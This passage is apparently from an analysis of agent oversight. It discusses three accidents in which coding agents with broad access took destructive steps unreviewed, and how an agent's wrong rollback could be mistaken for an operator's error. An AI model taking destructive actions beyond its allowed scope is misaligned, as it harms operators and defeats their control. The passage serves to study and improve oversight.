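The three accidents also involved coding agents with broad access, and none of the accounts describes a person reviewing the destructive step and approving it by mistake. The accidents support enforcing limits on credentials and deletion, but they provide little evidence about how well reviewers work or how typed action plans fail. If an agent proposed a well-formed rollback to the wrong release, the failure would look like an ordinary operator's error, and the incident report might not mention the agent. Operators could count such failures only if they recorded who or what proposed each change and which checks it passed.
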